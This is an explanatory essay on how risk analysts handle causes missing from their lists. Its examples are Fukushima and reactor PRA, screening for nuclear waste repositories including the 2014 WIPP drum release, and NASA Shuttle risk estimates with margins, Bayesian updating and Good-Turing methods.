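The accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan on March 11, 2011 also ended in a way analysts had long expected. An earthquake cut the plant off from outside power, and the emergency diesel generators started. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded most of the generators, along with switchboards and batteries, and the cores of three reactors melted.

A station blackout is the loss of both outside power and the main backup generators. Bensi and colleagues point out that the 1975 study identified it as a potentially significant contributor to risk. In later models of some plants, it accounts for 70 percent or more of the core-damage frequency. Peach Bottom, one of the two plants in the study, was similar in design to the reactors that melted down at Fukushima.

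The analyses lacked a realistic probability for the flood. The plant's defenses were designed for a tsunami of less than 6 meters, and the wave was about 14 meters high. Engineers at the plant's owner had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami there could exceed 15 meters, but the company had not acted on the result. People had known the flood was possible and set that aside, so it is a poor example of an unknown unknown. It was also an effective common cause of failure, because generators meant to back each other up were low enough for the same water to reach them. Bensi and colleagues add that analysts usually study earthquakes, floods and high winds separately, and so may miss what happens when hazards combine.

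The hydrogen explosions in the days that followed are a better example of a missing pathway. Overheated fuel cladding reacts with steam to produce hydrogen, which can burn. In the event tree appendix, the NRC considered hydrogen burning in a boiling-water reactor's containment but left it off the tree. It reasoned that if the containment leaked very little, rising pressure would burst it before any hydrogen burned. If the containment leaked more, the hydrogen would probably escape before enough built up inside to burn.

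Both halves of that argument are about hydrogen inside the containment. At Fukushima, hydrogen got into the larger buildings around the containments, mixed with air and exploded in three of them. The blasts damaged hoses and cables that crews had laid to save neighboring reactors. The study's tree included other ways for the outer building to fail, so its estimate of the release from a single reactor might not have been far off. But the tree had no branch for an explosion that disrupts cooling at the reactor next door. The team had assumed, without saying so, that hydrogen stopped mattering once it leaked out of the containment. They had also analyzed reactors one at a time and multiplied the result by 100, a method that cannot account for an accident at one reactor causing an accident at another.

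### Comparing the estimates with the record

Power reactors worldwide have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, with three well-known core-melt accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986, and Fukushima. The table compares this record with the study's figure of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. Reactor-years are approximate, and the last column gives the chance of at least the observed number of accidents if the study's figure were right and accidents were independent.

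| Record | Reactor-years | Expected accidents | Actual accidents | Chance of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States to March 1979 | 400 | 0.02 | 1 | 2% |
| United States to 2026 | 5,000 | 0.25 | 1 | 22% |
| World to 2026 | 20,000 | 1 | 3 | 8% |

The first row makes the study look worse than it should, because its count ends at the accident. The second row is consistent with the study, but also with a rate several times higher, since one accident is very little evidence. Owners of American plants have since done their own assessments, and typically reported core-damage frequencies between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 per year. The American record is not enough to distinguish between those figures either.

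The world record looks worse for the study, though people dispute which reactors should be counted. Chernobyl's reactor used graphite to sustain the chain reaction, became unstable at low power and had no Western-style containment. Rasmussen's team had studied only American water-cooled designs, so defenders of PRA leave Chernobyl out. That leaves two accidents where the study would predict slightly fewer than one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

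Critics answer that every accident looks special afterward, and that removing each design that fails will always leave a good record. They can also add cases, such as the gas-cooled reactors at Saint-Laurent in France, where fuel melted in 1969 and 1980. The rate also depends on whether Fukushima counts as one accident or as three melted cores. Counting cores gives five in 20,000 reactor-years, or one in 4,000, while counting accidents gives three, or about one in 6,700.

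Leaving out Chernobyl is reasonable when judging how safe an American reactor is, but less so when judging how far to trust engineers' estimates in general, because the people who ran Chernobyl also thought their reactor was safe. Fukushima cannot be excluded on the same grounds, because its reactors closely resembled one the study had analyzed. The record suggests that core melts have been a few times more frequent than the 1975 estimate, although it is too short to prove this. Part of the gap may arise because the record includes accidents from every cause and the estimate does not. NASA later tried to measure the risk from omitted causes statistically for the Space Shuttle.

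The NRC warns in the Reactor Safety Study against extending its results beyond 100 reactors and about five years, a period that included the Three Mile Island accident. The agency expected plants to keep getting safer, which would make the figures too pessimistic.

### How the NRC handles omissions now

The NRC still uses PRA, but no longer relies on the total alone. Its procedure for handling uncertainty is in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (NUREG-1855), which Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) revised after a public workshop and a trial application. Under the guidance, a plant owner who wants to change something first works out which hazards and operating conditions could affect the decision, then checks whether the PRA covers them. The PRA may leave out earthquakes, for example, or model accidents at full power but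 not during shutdown.

For each gap, the owner first tries screening, which means showing that the missing item is too unimportant to analyze in full. Screening can be qualitative, as when the owner of a plant far inland leaves out tsunamis, or quantitative, using a bounding calculation. Suppose a large aircraft would hit the site once in 10 million years. Even if the owner assumes that every such crash melts the core, which is surely too pessimistic, the contribution is at most one in 10 million per year, or a thousandth of a limit of one in 10,000 per year.

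If an item does not pass, the owner can add it to the PRA, narrow the proposed change, or offer extra precautions or monitoring. NRC staff then review the result.

A bounding calculation is only as reliable as the frequency it starts from. The aircraft example is pessimistic only in its second step, which assumes that every crash melts the core. If crashes were a thousand times more frequent than estimated, the bound would be too low by the same factor. The owner of Fukushima could have assumed the worst about what a 14-meter wave would do and still dismissed the risk by treating such a wave as practically impossible.

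The NRC still depends on safety margins and defense in depth for pathways that nobody has thought of, and its 1995 policy on PRA says that risk calculations should support defense in depth. Drouin and colleagues also call for monitoring, feedback and corrective action after the NRC approves a change.

Defense in depth can protect against an unknown pathway because some layers work regardless of what went wrong before them. The containment at Three Mile Island held back the radioactivity although nobody had designed it with confused operators in mind. At Browns Ferry, the ordinary pumps saved the core after the fire disabled the emergency ones. Engineers can also use the backward argument to decide where to put barriers. If every release has to pass through a few physical conditions, they can put a barrier at each of them without knowing every route that leads there.

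The layers have to fail independently, however, and Fukushima's did not. Counting four layers of protection can repeat the mistake of multiplying the failure probabilities of two pumps in the same room when a flood could disable both. In 2012 the NRC ordered American plants to prepare for a disaster beyond what their designs assumed. The plants now keep portable pumps and generators in protected storage, ready to cool the fuel whatever has cut off the power. Crews still have to reach this equipment and connect it, and Bensi and colleagues note that a regional disaster can also affect access to the site.

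## How nuclear waste repositories screen their lists

A closed waste repository will have no crew to respond to an accident nobody foresaw, as a crew with portable pumps might at a reactor. Many countries with nuclear power plan to bury their most dangerous waste hundreds of meters underground, behind several barriers, and then seal the tunnels permanently. *Scenario Analysis for the Safety Assessment of Nuclear Waste Repositories* (Tosoni, Salo and Zio, 2018) notes that 99.9 percent of the initial inventory in spent fuel decays within 10,000 years. The rest remains hazardous for much longer, so an assessment may have to cover up to a million years.

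Over that time the climate may pass through several ice ages, and the people living above the waste may not know it is there. Analysts also cannot learn from surprises as the reactor industry did after Three Mile Island, because everyone who could have corrected an omission will be dead by the time it shows. They therefore have to argue before the repository closes that their list is good enough. The Finnish nuclear regulator was not fully convinced by that argument for the planned repository at Olkiluoto, because it thought the choice of scenarios might fall short of "comprehensiveness".

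### Compiling the international list

Repository analysts list features, events and processes (FEPs). Features are physical parts of the system, such as the waste containers or the soil. Events, such as a gas explosion, are brief compared with the period assessed, while processes, such as corrosion, go on for much of it. Analysts combine FEPs into pathways, which they call scenarios, so they can list every FEP and still miss a dangerous combination.

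The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), an intergovernmental body based in Paris, set up a working group in 1993 to produce a list that any country could use. The NEA's *Features, Events and Processes (FEPs) for Geologic Disposal of Radioactive Waste* (2000) describes how the group compiled it. National lists already existed, but one from the early 1980s had about 60 entries, while later Canadian and British lists had nearly 300.

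A subgroup tried several methods and decided that brainstorming alone was slow and likely to leave gaps. It took a list of about 130 entries from a 1992 NEA report, sorted the entries under a new classification, and merged duplicates. It then found some omissions by trying to match entries from national projects to the draft. The final list had 134 entries, each with a definition.

The group aimed for 100 to 200 entries, because users can get to know a list of that length and a more detailed one is harder to keep complete. "Container materials and characteristics" was about the right level of detail, whereas a particular metal was too specific. The NEA said that nobody can demonstrate completeness, and claimed only that the list was comprehensive "in a broad sense rather than in a detailed sense". The list included an entry for undetected features in the rock and another for "miscellaneous"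 FEPs, which has no more content than Kaplan and Garrick's "other" row.

### Mapping and screening

Each repository project also keeps its own list, fitted to its site, waste and design. Analysts map this list onto the international one by reading each project entry's description and linking the entry to at least one international entry, preferably no more than two. For example, one Canadian entry on the repository vault maps to two international entries, one on biological processes in the waste and engineered barriers and one on how microbes and plants affect the movement of contaminants.

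The mapping is more useful when read from the international list to the project's list. If an international entry has no project entry linked to it, the analysts have either missed something or need to explain why it does not apply. But a single link is enough to make an international entry look covered. A project that has considered earthquakes cracking the rock can link that entry to "mechanical processes and conditions" and still have missed a different mechanical process.

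Analysts then screen the entries, much as a reactor's owner screens the gaps in a PRA. They usually leave an entry out because it is too unlikely, would have too little effect, or falls outside what the regulations require. For instance, regulators may tell them to ignore the possibility that people will dig up the waste deliberately. Such a rule limits what the assessment has to cover, but it isn't evidence that the danger is small.

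The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) in New Mexico is a repository for plutonium-contaminated waste from the American weapons program. Federal rules let its analysts leave out any event with less than one chance in 10,000 of happening over 10,000 years.

Meteorite impact, which has its own entry on the 2000 list, shows how such a threshold works. The analysts first have to say what an impact would do. For a repository 650 meters down, they might conclude that only an impact leaving a crater about two kilometers wide could crack the rock as far as the waste. Suppose that such impacts happen somewhere on Earth once in 5,000 years, and that one would have to hit a particular area of 10 square kilometers to cause damage. The Earth's surface is about 510 million square kilometers, so the probability over 10,000 years is

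(10 / 510,000,000) × (10,000 / 5,000) ≈ 0.00000004

or about one in 25 million. This is 2,500 times below the threshold, so the analysts screen the entry out as too unlikely and record their reasoning. A reviewer can dispute the impact rate or the size of the area, but would have to find an enormous error to change the outcome.

Few entries pass by such a wide margin, and screening them one at a time ignores their combined probability. If 100 entries each have a probability just under one in 10,000, together they could contribute almost 1 percent. Analysts could also get a serious hazard under the threshold by splitting it into enough narrow entries.

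The other problem is that FEPs affect one another. In many designs, a layer of clay surrounds each waste canister. Groundwater makes the clay swell, which changes how easily water passes through it and therefore how the groundwater flows. Tosoni and colleagues describe diagrams and matrices that analysts use to record such interactions. A matrix of the 134 international entries would have 17,822 cells (134 × 133), one for each effect of one entry on another, and would still leave out what happens when three or four entries combine.

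### Testing the arguments for comprehensiveness

Similar lists from teams in different countries are good evidence of completeness only if the teams worked independently, and many did not. The 1992 list that the NEA group started from was based on work for Nirex, a British waste company. Belgian and Dutch analysts based their lists on it, and the Dutch also took descriptions from the Belgian work. The NEA group used the 1992 list as one of the three databases it mapped while developing its draft. Because the draft was built from that list, the two were bound to match well.

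A Swedish exercise in 1989 was a better test. Four groups of experts, including people from other countries and disciplines, drew up lists semi-independently. Tosoni and colleagues note that people in workshops drop ideas to fit in with the group, and working separately reduces this problem. It helps less with another problem they describe, which is that experts look mainly for features, events and processes (FEPs) they already know.

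Analysts can also check a list by working from the bottom up, from each feature, event or process (FEP) to what it could do to the repository, and from the top down, from a failed barrier to its possible causes. For the top-down check, they set targets for each barrier. In some Swedish and Finnish analyses, the clay should stay below 100 °C and keep a density between 1,800 and 2,050 kilograms per cubic meter. Engineers can then study what happens if the clay's density falls below that range, even if they don't know what would cause it.

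Like the Reactor Safety Study's argument from melted fuel, the top-down audit does not supply probabilities. It also assumes that a barrier will work if it meets all its targets. In Sweden, corrosion was on everyone's list, but some researchers claimed that the copper canisters could corrode even in water without oxygen, which the repository's developers disputed. In 2018 a court advised against approving the repository until the developers had resolved doubts about the canisters, though the government approved it in 2022.

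The third argument is that analysts now find few new entries. The NEA's *International Features, Events and Processes (IFEP) List for the Deep Geological Disposal* (2019) has 268 entries, twice as many as in 2000. But that count includes group headings, and the first ten entries all correspond to older ones. The NEA says a later review of lists from recently published safety cases led only to a minor update in 2024.

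This would be stronger evidence if people had kept searching in new places. The NEA recommends its list as a starting point for new projects and then updates it from those projects' lists, so it is not surprising that most of the same entries come back. Broad entries can also hide discoveries. If chemists find a new way for containers to fail, analysts can file it under "chemical processes" without adding a line to the international list. The number of entries may stay the same even if experts' understanding of the danger changes considerably.

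### Estimating what two teams missed

The overlap between two lists can give a rough estimate of how much both have missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in the next.

Suppose one team finds 40 hazards and another finds 30, with 20 in common. The second team has found half of the first team's hazards. If it has also found half of all hazards, its 30 must be half of the total:

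N = (40 × 30) / 20 = 60

Between them, the teams have found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 hazards, so 10 remain unfound.

The result depends heavily on how many hazards the reader counts as the same. A lenient reader who finds 24 matches would estimate a total of 50, with 4 unfound, while a strict reader who finds 15 would estimate 80, with 25 unfound. Even if everyone agrees on 20 matches, chance could easily shift the estimated total by 10 in either direction.

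A more serious problem is that the formula assumes the second team is as likely to find a hazard the first team missed as one the first team found. Suppose there are 100 hazards, 40 of which nobody on either team can imagine. The first team finds two-thirds of the other 60 and the second team finds half, independently. On average they will find 40 and 30, with 20 in common, as before. The formula still gives a total of 60, but 50 hazards remain unfound instead of 10.

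The same thing happens in a milder form whenever hazards that are hard for one team are also hard for the other. If p₁ and p₂ are the teams' average chances of finding a hazard, and c is the covariance of those chances across hazards (how far they rise and fall together), the estimate will be roughly

estimated total ≈ true total × p₁p₂ / (p₁p₂ + c)

In the example, p₁ is 0.4, p₂ is 0.3 and c is 0.08, so the estimate is 100 × 0.12 / 0.20 = 60. The estimate is right only if c is zero, and two lists alone are not enough to determine c. For teams with similar training, c is probably positive, so the estimate is better read as a minimum. If one team is made up of geologists and the other of chemists, c may be negative because each team finds what the other overlooks, and the estimate will then be too high.

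Even if analysts knew how many hazards were missing from their list, they wouldn't know how much risk those hazards add, because one missing hazard could matter more than ten others. They would still have to work out whether the missing hazards could change their conclusion.

### Comprehensive enough for a verdict

*Scenario comprehensiveness in risk analysis* (Tosoni, Salo and Zio, 2019) defines a set of scenarios as comprehensive if the remaining uncertainty about the risk is small enough for analysts to decide whether the system is safe. Completeness is therefore judged relative to a decision. Analysts can conclude that a repository is safe if even the highest plausible estimate of the risk is below the limit, and that it is unsafe if even the lowest is above it.

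Aalto University's *Defence of doctoral thesis in the field of systems and operations research*, a summary of Tosoni's dissertation, points out that European repository analysts have traditionally used a handful of what-if scenarios without probabilities. With this approach, analysts can't tell how much it matters if one of the scenarios exceeds the dose limit or, if none does, how many other possible futures would.

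*Comprehensiveness of scenarios in the safety assessment of nuclear waste repositories* (Tosoni, Salo and colleagues, 2019) instead calculates a range for the probability that the dose exceeds a safety threshold. The method uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probabilities for each factor depend on the factors that feed into it. Analysts give each factor a few possible states, such as fast or slow degradation. They enter ranges of probabilities rather than single numbers, and a computer searches those ranges for the lowest and highest overall probability of exceeding the threshold.

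*Definition of the data for comprehensiveness in scenario analysis* (Tosoni, Salo and colleagues, 2020) sets out the inputs for a test of the method on a model of a near-surface repository at Dessel in Belgium. The network has nine factors, including earthquakes, water flow and the width of cracks in the concrete. Eight of them directly affect the dose. Six of these eight have two states and the other two have three, which makes 2⁶ × 3² = 576 combinations.

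Some of the input ranges are very wide. The blocks containing the waste have a 29.5 percent chance of degrading "very fast" under one set of assumptions and a 0.1 percent chance under another. The method allows both figures and any weighted average of them.

For the dose itself, the team ran computer simulations and used the imprecise Dirichlet model to turn the results into probability ranges. In the model's simplest form, if k out of n simulations exceed the threshold, the probability lies between k/(n + s) and (k + s)/(n + s), where a larger s gives a wider, more cautious range. If s is 2 and none of three simulations exceeds the threshold, the range is 0 to 40 percent. If none of 300 does, the range is 0 to 0.7 percent. Analysts therefore cannot treat a combination as safe after only a few simulations.

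The overall probability of exceeding the threshold was between 0.03 and 99 percent in one result and between 3.3 and 86 percent in another. Tosoni and colleagues concluded that they might not have achieved comprehensiveness, which is an understatement given such wide ranges. They stressed that this was not a real safety assessment, and most of the input probabilities were their own assumptions, so the result is no reason to worry about Dessel. It does show that the method can return an inconclusive answer, whereas a few what-if scenarios that all stay below the limit can look reassuring even if they cover very little.

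More simulations would narrow the part of the range that comes from having run too few, but they would not resolve disagreements between experts or reveal a missing factor, which the error band on a PRA doesn't do either. If the team had forgotten earthquakes, the range might even have been narrower, with fewer uncertain inputs. Tosoni and colleagues accept in their earlier review that unknown unknowns are very unlikely to get onto a list of FEPs at any stage. Their definition of comprehensiveness is sound, but the calculation tests it only for the factors in the network.

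### The 2014 drum release

WIPP has one of the more thorough lists. Its 1996 assessment covered about 240 FEPs, with detailed arguments for each one screened out. On February 14, 2014, a drum of waste burst in one of its underground rooms. Los Alamos National Laboratory had packed the drum with nitrate salts and added a wheat-based cat litter to soak up liquid. Nitrates help other materials burn, and the litter acted as fuel, so the mixture heated up until it burst the drum. A monitor detected radioactivity and the ventilation switched to filters, but some air leaked past them. About 20 workers took in small amounts of radioactive material, and WIPP buried no more waste until January 2017.

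The FEP list concerns the period after closure, so the accident does not show that the list failed. The NEA's international list also leaves out operational safety. Its entry on "accidents and unplanned events" covers accidents before closure only if they could affect the repository's long-term performance. The release matters to the long-term assessment mainly because that assessment depends on what is in the drums when the repository closes, and the rules did not allow this drum's contents.

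The accident at WIPP tested a separate safety analysis, which covered the site's operations. The site's rules banned ignitable and reactive waste, and the analysis's conclusions depended on the assumption that the laboratories packing the drums followed those rules. The assumption was false for more than one drum, since Los Alamos had packed hundreds of others in a similar way.

Chemists already knew that nitrates and organic material could react dangerously, so the reaction was not an unknown unknown either. Specialists had recommended an inorganic absorbent, but the packing procedure at Los Alamos called for an organic one. The international list already had entries for accidents, quality control and chemical processes in the waste, each broad enough to include the drum. But to find the danger, someone would have had to check the packing instructions against the chemistry of the waste.

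## How NASA estimated Shuttle risk from causes not on its list

Repository analysts will never find out whether their estimates were right, but NASA had a better chance because the Space Shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011. The Shuttle was a winged orbiter launched on a large external fuel tank, with a solid-fuel rocket booster on either side. NASA lost two orbiters and all 14 people aboard. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, and Columbia broke up while returning to Earth in February 2003.

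### From 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 12

The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident. In his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* (1986), he wrote that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

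NASA's range safety officer had estimated the risk by counting past failures. Of nearly 2,900 rocket flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature rockets, in which engineers had already fixed the early design errors, and that careful inspection might bring the figure below 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that those rockets were unmanned, and that because the Shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

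Counting past failures, unlike listing pathways, estimates the total risk from both listed and unlisted causes, because the 121 failures include any rocket that failed for a reason nobody had foreseen. But the estimate may be off, because the Shuttle may have been safer or riskier than the rockets counted.

The table combines the two estimates Feynman reported with others that Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett collected in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (2015).

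| Date | Source of the estimate | Chance of loss per flight |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | J. H. Wiggins Co., from engineering judgment | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 1983 | Weatherwax, making more use of failure data | About 1 in 35 |
| 1986 | NASA managers | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1986 | Working engineers | About 1 in 100 |
| 1995 | NASA's first in-house PRA, limited in scope | 1 in 131 |
| 1998 | Unpublished NASA analysis | 1 in 234 |
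| 2003–2010 | Full PRAs after Columbia | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |
| 2011 | NASA, looking back at the first flight | 1 in 12 |

The last row comes from Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*. She used the latest Shuttle PRA, which drew on 30 years of flights and both accidents, to calculate the risk at earlier points in the program. A 2011 news report on collectSPACE, a space history website, gave slightly different figures from NASA's study: 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, which ended with Challenger.

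The flight record alone does not show that the risk was as high as 1 in 10. The chance of exactly one loss in 25 flights is about 20 percent whether the risk per flight is 1 in 10 or 1 in 100. The record therefore does not favor the retrospective figure over the engineers' estimate, and the retrospective figure depends on the PRA model. The record does count heavily against the managers' figure, which implies only a 1 in 4,000 chance of any loss in 25 flights.

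That figure may be too high. Benjamin and colleagues fitted a curve to the retrospective estimates, and adding up the risk along it gives between six and seven expected losses in 135 flights. If that were right, the chance of losing two or fewer Shuttles, as NASA did, would be about 4 percent. Either NASA was lucky, or analysts who know how the two Shuttles failed give those failures too much weight. The figure could also be too low, because Hamlin's model includes only causes that NASA knew about by the end of the program.

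### Causes that engineers had seen and underrated

The total risk estimate is too low if the list omits a pathway or gives one far too low a probability. But a cause whose probability was underrated has often left evidence that someone could have interpreted differently. Benjamin and colleagues classify both Shuttle accidents as the result of underrated causes.

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of Challenger's boosters. On several early flights, hot gas eroded the rings or blew past them. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reported that a NASA manager asked Thiokol, which made the boosters, to determine whether the erosion was acceptable and, if so, why. NASA did not require Thiokol to finish the work before the next launch, in April 1984, when an O-ring eroded to a depth of 0.034 inches.

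In slides on the accident, NASA (2021) lists what followed. To fix the seals, the design team began a 27-month program in mid-1984 that would have ended in the fall of 1986. In August 1985, a 54-page presentation at NASA headquarters warned that the secondary seal might not hold and urged faster work. The Shuttle kept flying, and a joint failed completely on January 28, 1986.

Officials justified continuing to fly by claiming a safety factor of three, because erosion on an earlier flight had reached only a third of the ring's radius, and a test had shown that a ring failed only when cut to a depth of one radius. Feynman replied that a safety factor is spare strength in a part that is working as designed. If a bridge carries its expected load and a crack appears a third of the way through a beam, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack.

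NASA also had a mathematical model of the erosion. It used physical laws to estimate the heat reaching the ring, but its formula for how much rubber would burn away came from fitting a line to data on a similar material. Some of those data points were twice the fitted value, so erosion twice as deep as predicted would not have been surprising. Nobody understood why some joints eroded and others did not, and a formula fitted to past erosion could not show how deep the next case would go.

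Similarly, engineers knew before the Columbia accident that insulating foam from the external tank could come off and damage the orbiter. During Columbia's launch, a piece of foam punched a hole in the heat-resistant panels on the front edge of the wing, and hot gas entered through the hole during reentry. According to Benjamin and colleagues, NASA had not adequately tested its model of foam damage to the wing's edge across the full range of flight conditions. They also blame overconfidence from earlier successes.

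A more thorough search for new pathways would probably not have prevented either accident, since the pathways that led to both were already known. Treating each unexpected sign of damage as evidence against the risk estimate might have prevented them. But two accidents are too few to show that the Shuttle had no dangerous unknown pathways.

### A margin for missing causes

Engineers routinely set aside extra money, time and weight for a new project, but space, nuclear and weapons programs had traditionally compared the calculated accident probability with the limit without adding any reserve. Benjamin and colleagues argue for adding a reserve to accident probabilities too. They point to costs, which are easier to check than accident probabilities. Apollo, the Shuttle, and the Hubble and Webb telescopes each cost between three and five times the early estimate.

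Their remedy is a multiplier, K, for a system that has not yet flown:

P(total) = K × P(known)

The margin is K − 1, the ratio of unknown and underrated risk to known risk. A margin of 4 therefore makes the total risk five times the known risk. If the highest acceptable total risk were 1 in 30, the limit NASA's inspector general gives for crews on the first Artemis moon landings, the PRA estimate would have to be 1 in 150 or lower.

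To find K for the Shuttle, Benjamin and colleagues compared two versions of the retrospective estimate. The first used everything NASA had learned. The second used the low probabilities NASA assigned to booster failure and debris strikes at the end of the program, to imitate an analyst who had not seen the accidents. For the time just before Challenger's last flight, the first estimate was about five times the second.

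They compared early failures of other rockets with later ones. Nineteen launch systems that first flew between 1957 and 1998 failed on 28 percent of their first five launches, but on 7 percent of all launches up to 1999. Some of that improvement came from reducing known risks, so they tried to separate the two effects. They put K at about 10 for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, which engineers had developed in a great hurry, and about 3 for the American Atlas. They put it at about 1 for Delta, because engineers had based that rocket on an older one, Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable.

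Reactors gave them a K of 4 to 10, from the comparison of core melts with the Reactor Safety Study's estimate. Data on machinery and military equipment gave values of about 3 to 6. From all this they drew up guidelines, which they describe as indications of typical size and not as rules:

| Margin ratio (K − 1) | Conditions | Historical basis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 flights, and a risk that has leveled off | Shuttle and three rocket families after 125 flights |
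| About 1 | Little time pressure, safety ahead of cost and schedule, open management, familiar technology | Delta |
| About 2 | Significant time pressure and new technology, but safety first and open management | Shuttle, if it had started with the post-Columbia improvements |
| About 4 | Significant time pressure, new technology, cost or schedule at least as important as safety, hierarchical management | Shuttle |
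| Up to 9 | Extreme time pressure, cost or schedule well ahead of safety, very hierarchical management, technology far beyond experience | Molniya and Soyuz |

The factors come from research on accidents. Parts that share pipes or react quickly to one another can spread a failure in ways nobody predicted, and scaling up a design can take it beyond what its builders understand. Dividing responsibility among organizations is dangerous without good oversight. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999, for example, because one organization's software used metric units and another entered data in imperial units.

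Some margin is sensible, but the sizes are less certain than they look in the table. Most of the rocket programs had no PRA, so nobody knows what a list drawn up at the time would have left out, and Benjamin and colleagues had to infer the "known" risk from the way failure rates fell. Each row is also based on about one program, and nobody has tested the rows on programs outside the original set. Even within that set, Delta does not fit, since its K of about 1 implies a margin ratio of 0, while the table gives it about 1. The top row is not especially cautious either, because NASA lost Columbia on the Shuttle's 113th flight, only 12 short of the 125 that would justify dropping the margin.

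Using a multiplier also assumes that unknown risk rises and falls with known risk. Benjamin and colleagues defend this by pointing out that many repairs protect against more than the accident that prompted them. After Columbia, NASA began photographing the orbiter's surface in space to look for foam damage, which would also reveal damage from tiny meteoroids. Benjamin and colleagues concede that the argument fails for a narrow repair. Suppose the known risk is 1 percent and K is 5, so the total is 5 percent. If engineers halve the known risk by fixing one valve, the formula reduces the total to 2.5 percent. But if the repair leaves the other 4 percent unchanged, the true total is 4.5 percent.

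### Putting unknown causes into the fault tree

The margin is added after the PRA is finished, whereas Everett and Dezfuli proposed changing the PRA itself. An ordinary fault tree joins the listed combinations of faults with an "or", so the system fails if any of them occurs. They add "unknown failure causes" as another entry under that "or", which they can do for each subsystem as well as for the whole vehicle.

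The new entry is as empty as Kaplan and Garrick's "other" row, so Everett and Dezfuli work out its probability by subtraction, starting from a belief about how often such a system fails for any reason. If that total is T and the listed causes contribute K (here a probability, not the multiplier), the unknown causes have a probability of

U = (T − K) / (1 − K)

If the total probability T is 30 percent and the listed probability is 10 percent, U is about 22 percent. The belief about T has to come from outside the PRA, usually from the record of similar systems. For example, launch vehicles have never done much better than one failure in 200 launches, so Everett and Dezfuli would doubt a claim that a new one will fail less than once in 500.

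Everett and Dezfuli then treat the PRA result as evidence about the total risk, T. If analysts think their list usually captures about 30 percent of the total risk and the PRA result is 10 percent, they would estimate the total at about 33 percent. Because these numbers are uncertain, Everett and Dezfuli represent them as probability distributions and combine them with Bayes' theorem.

Flight history can update the estimate in the same way. Everett and Dezfuli describe this step without working an example, but one can be calculated from their starting distribution, which is equivalent to having seen 6 failures in 20 flights, an average of 30 percent. After 24 flights without a loss, it becomes 6 failures in 44, or 14 percent. A loss on the next flight would bring it to 7 in 45, or 16 percent. The 24 successes would hardly change the estimate from an ordinary PRA, which is built from failure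 rates for parts, because a few successful flights add little to what engineers know about each part.

This calculation treats the failure probability as constant. In *A Bayesian Approach to Reliability Growth Modeling Using the SpaceX Falcon 9*, Everett and Dezfuli (2016) model reliability growth, the improvement that comes as engineers find and fix faults.

The proposal makes analysts state how incomplete they think their list is, and it can direct testing toward the subsystems most likely to have unknown causes of failure. But the estimated probability of unknown causes is only as accurate as the belief about T, so analysts who start out as confident as the managers will assign almost no probability to unknown causes.

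### What 24 safe flights could show

Before Challenger's last flight, the Shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. If each flight has the same probability p of a loss, and flights are independent, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)²⁴. To find the 95 percent upper bound, analysts look for the value of p at which the run would have had only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)²⁴ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117

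The bound is therefore about 12 percent, or roughly 1 in 9. Dividing 3 by the number of flights gives nearly the same answer, 12.5 percent, and is easier to remember. The bound covers causes nobody has thought of, because any of them could have ended the run.

The bound is also very weak. The 12 percent is the upper limit that 24 safe flights support, not an estimate of the risk. If the risk had been 1 in 10, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would have been about 8 percent, which is unlikely but not remarkable. NASA would have needed 299 flights without a loss to get the bound below 1 in 100, and about 300,000 to support the managers' figure. Feynman wrote, without using the formula, that a string of perfect flights gives no precise figure, only a rough limit that depends on the number of flights.

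For the main engines, Feynman had a record of failures to work from. They had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, mostly on test stands, with 13 of the failures in the first half of that time and 3 in the second. Engineers seemed to have solved many of the problems, but Feynman thought it reasonable to expect at least one surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine ran for about 500 seconds per flight, so he put the chance of failure at 1 in 500 per engine per flight. NASA's managers put the total probability of engine failure at 1 in 100,000. Feynman's figure was a guess, but he based it on how often the engines had surprised people before.

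### Counting causes seen only once

The Good-Turing estimate turns a record of past surprises into a probability. It is named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, who developed it while breaking codes in the Second World War. If analysts have recorded n incidents, and n₁ of them had causes that appear only once in the record, then

P(next incident has a new cause) ≈ n₁ / n

Suppose engineers have investigated 50 incidents, and 8 of them had causes seen only once. The probability that the next incident has a new cause is then about 8/50, or 16 percent.

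This works because a unique incident is one whose cause does not appear among the other 49. Eight of the 50 incidents are unique, so if each incident in turn had been the one still to come, 16 percent of them would have been surprises. With only eight unique causes, chance alone could easily move the estimate by five percentage points or more.

The Good-Turing estimate also depends on how finely engineers divide causes. Owen's *Shuttle Propulsion System Major Events and the Final 22 Flights* lists incidents that include the loss of both boosters after one launch, the shutdown of a main engine during another, and a launch on which only half of the explosive charges for releasing the vehicle fired. On another flight, a pressure measurement in an engine froze, and on yet another, tubes in an engine nozzle ruptured. If these five incidents have different causes, the estimate is 5/5, or 100 percent.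 If the three engine problems count as one cause, it falls to 2/5, or 40 percent. A list of memorable events is also a poor sample, because people leave out the familiar ones.

A new kind of incident is not necessarily a catastrophe. If there is one incident every two flights, 16 percent have new causes, and one in 50 of those destroys the vehicle, the risk per flight from new causes is

0.5 × 0.16 × 0.02 = 0.0016

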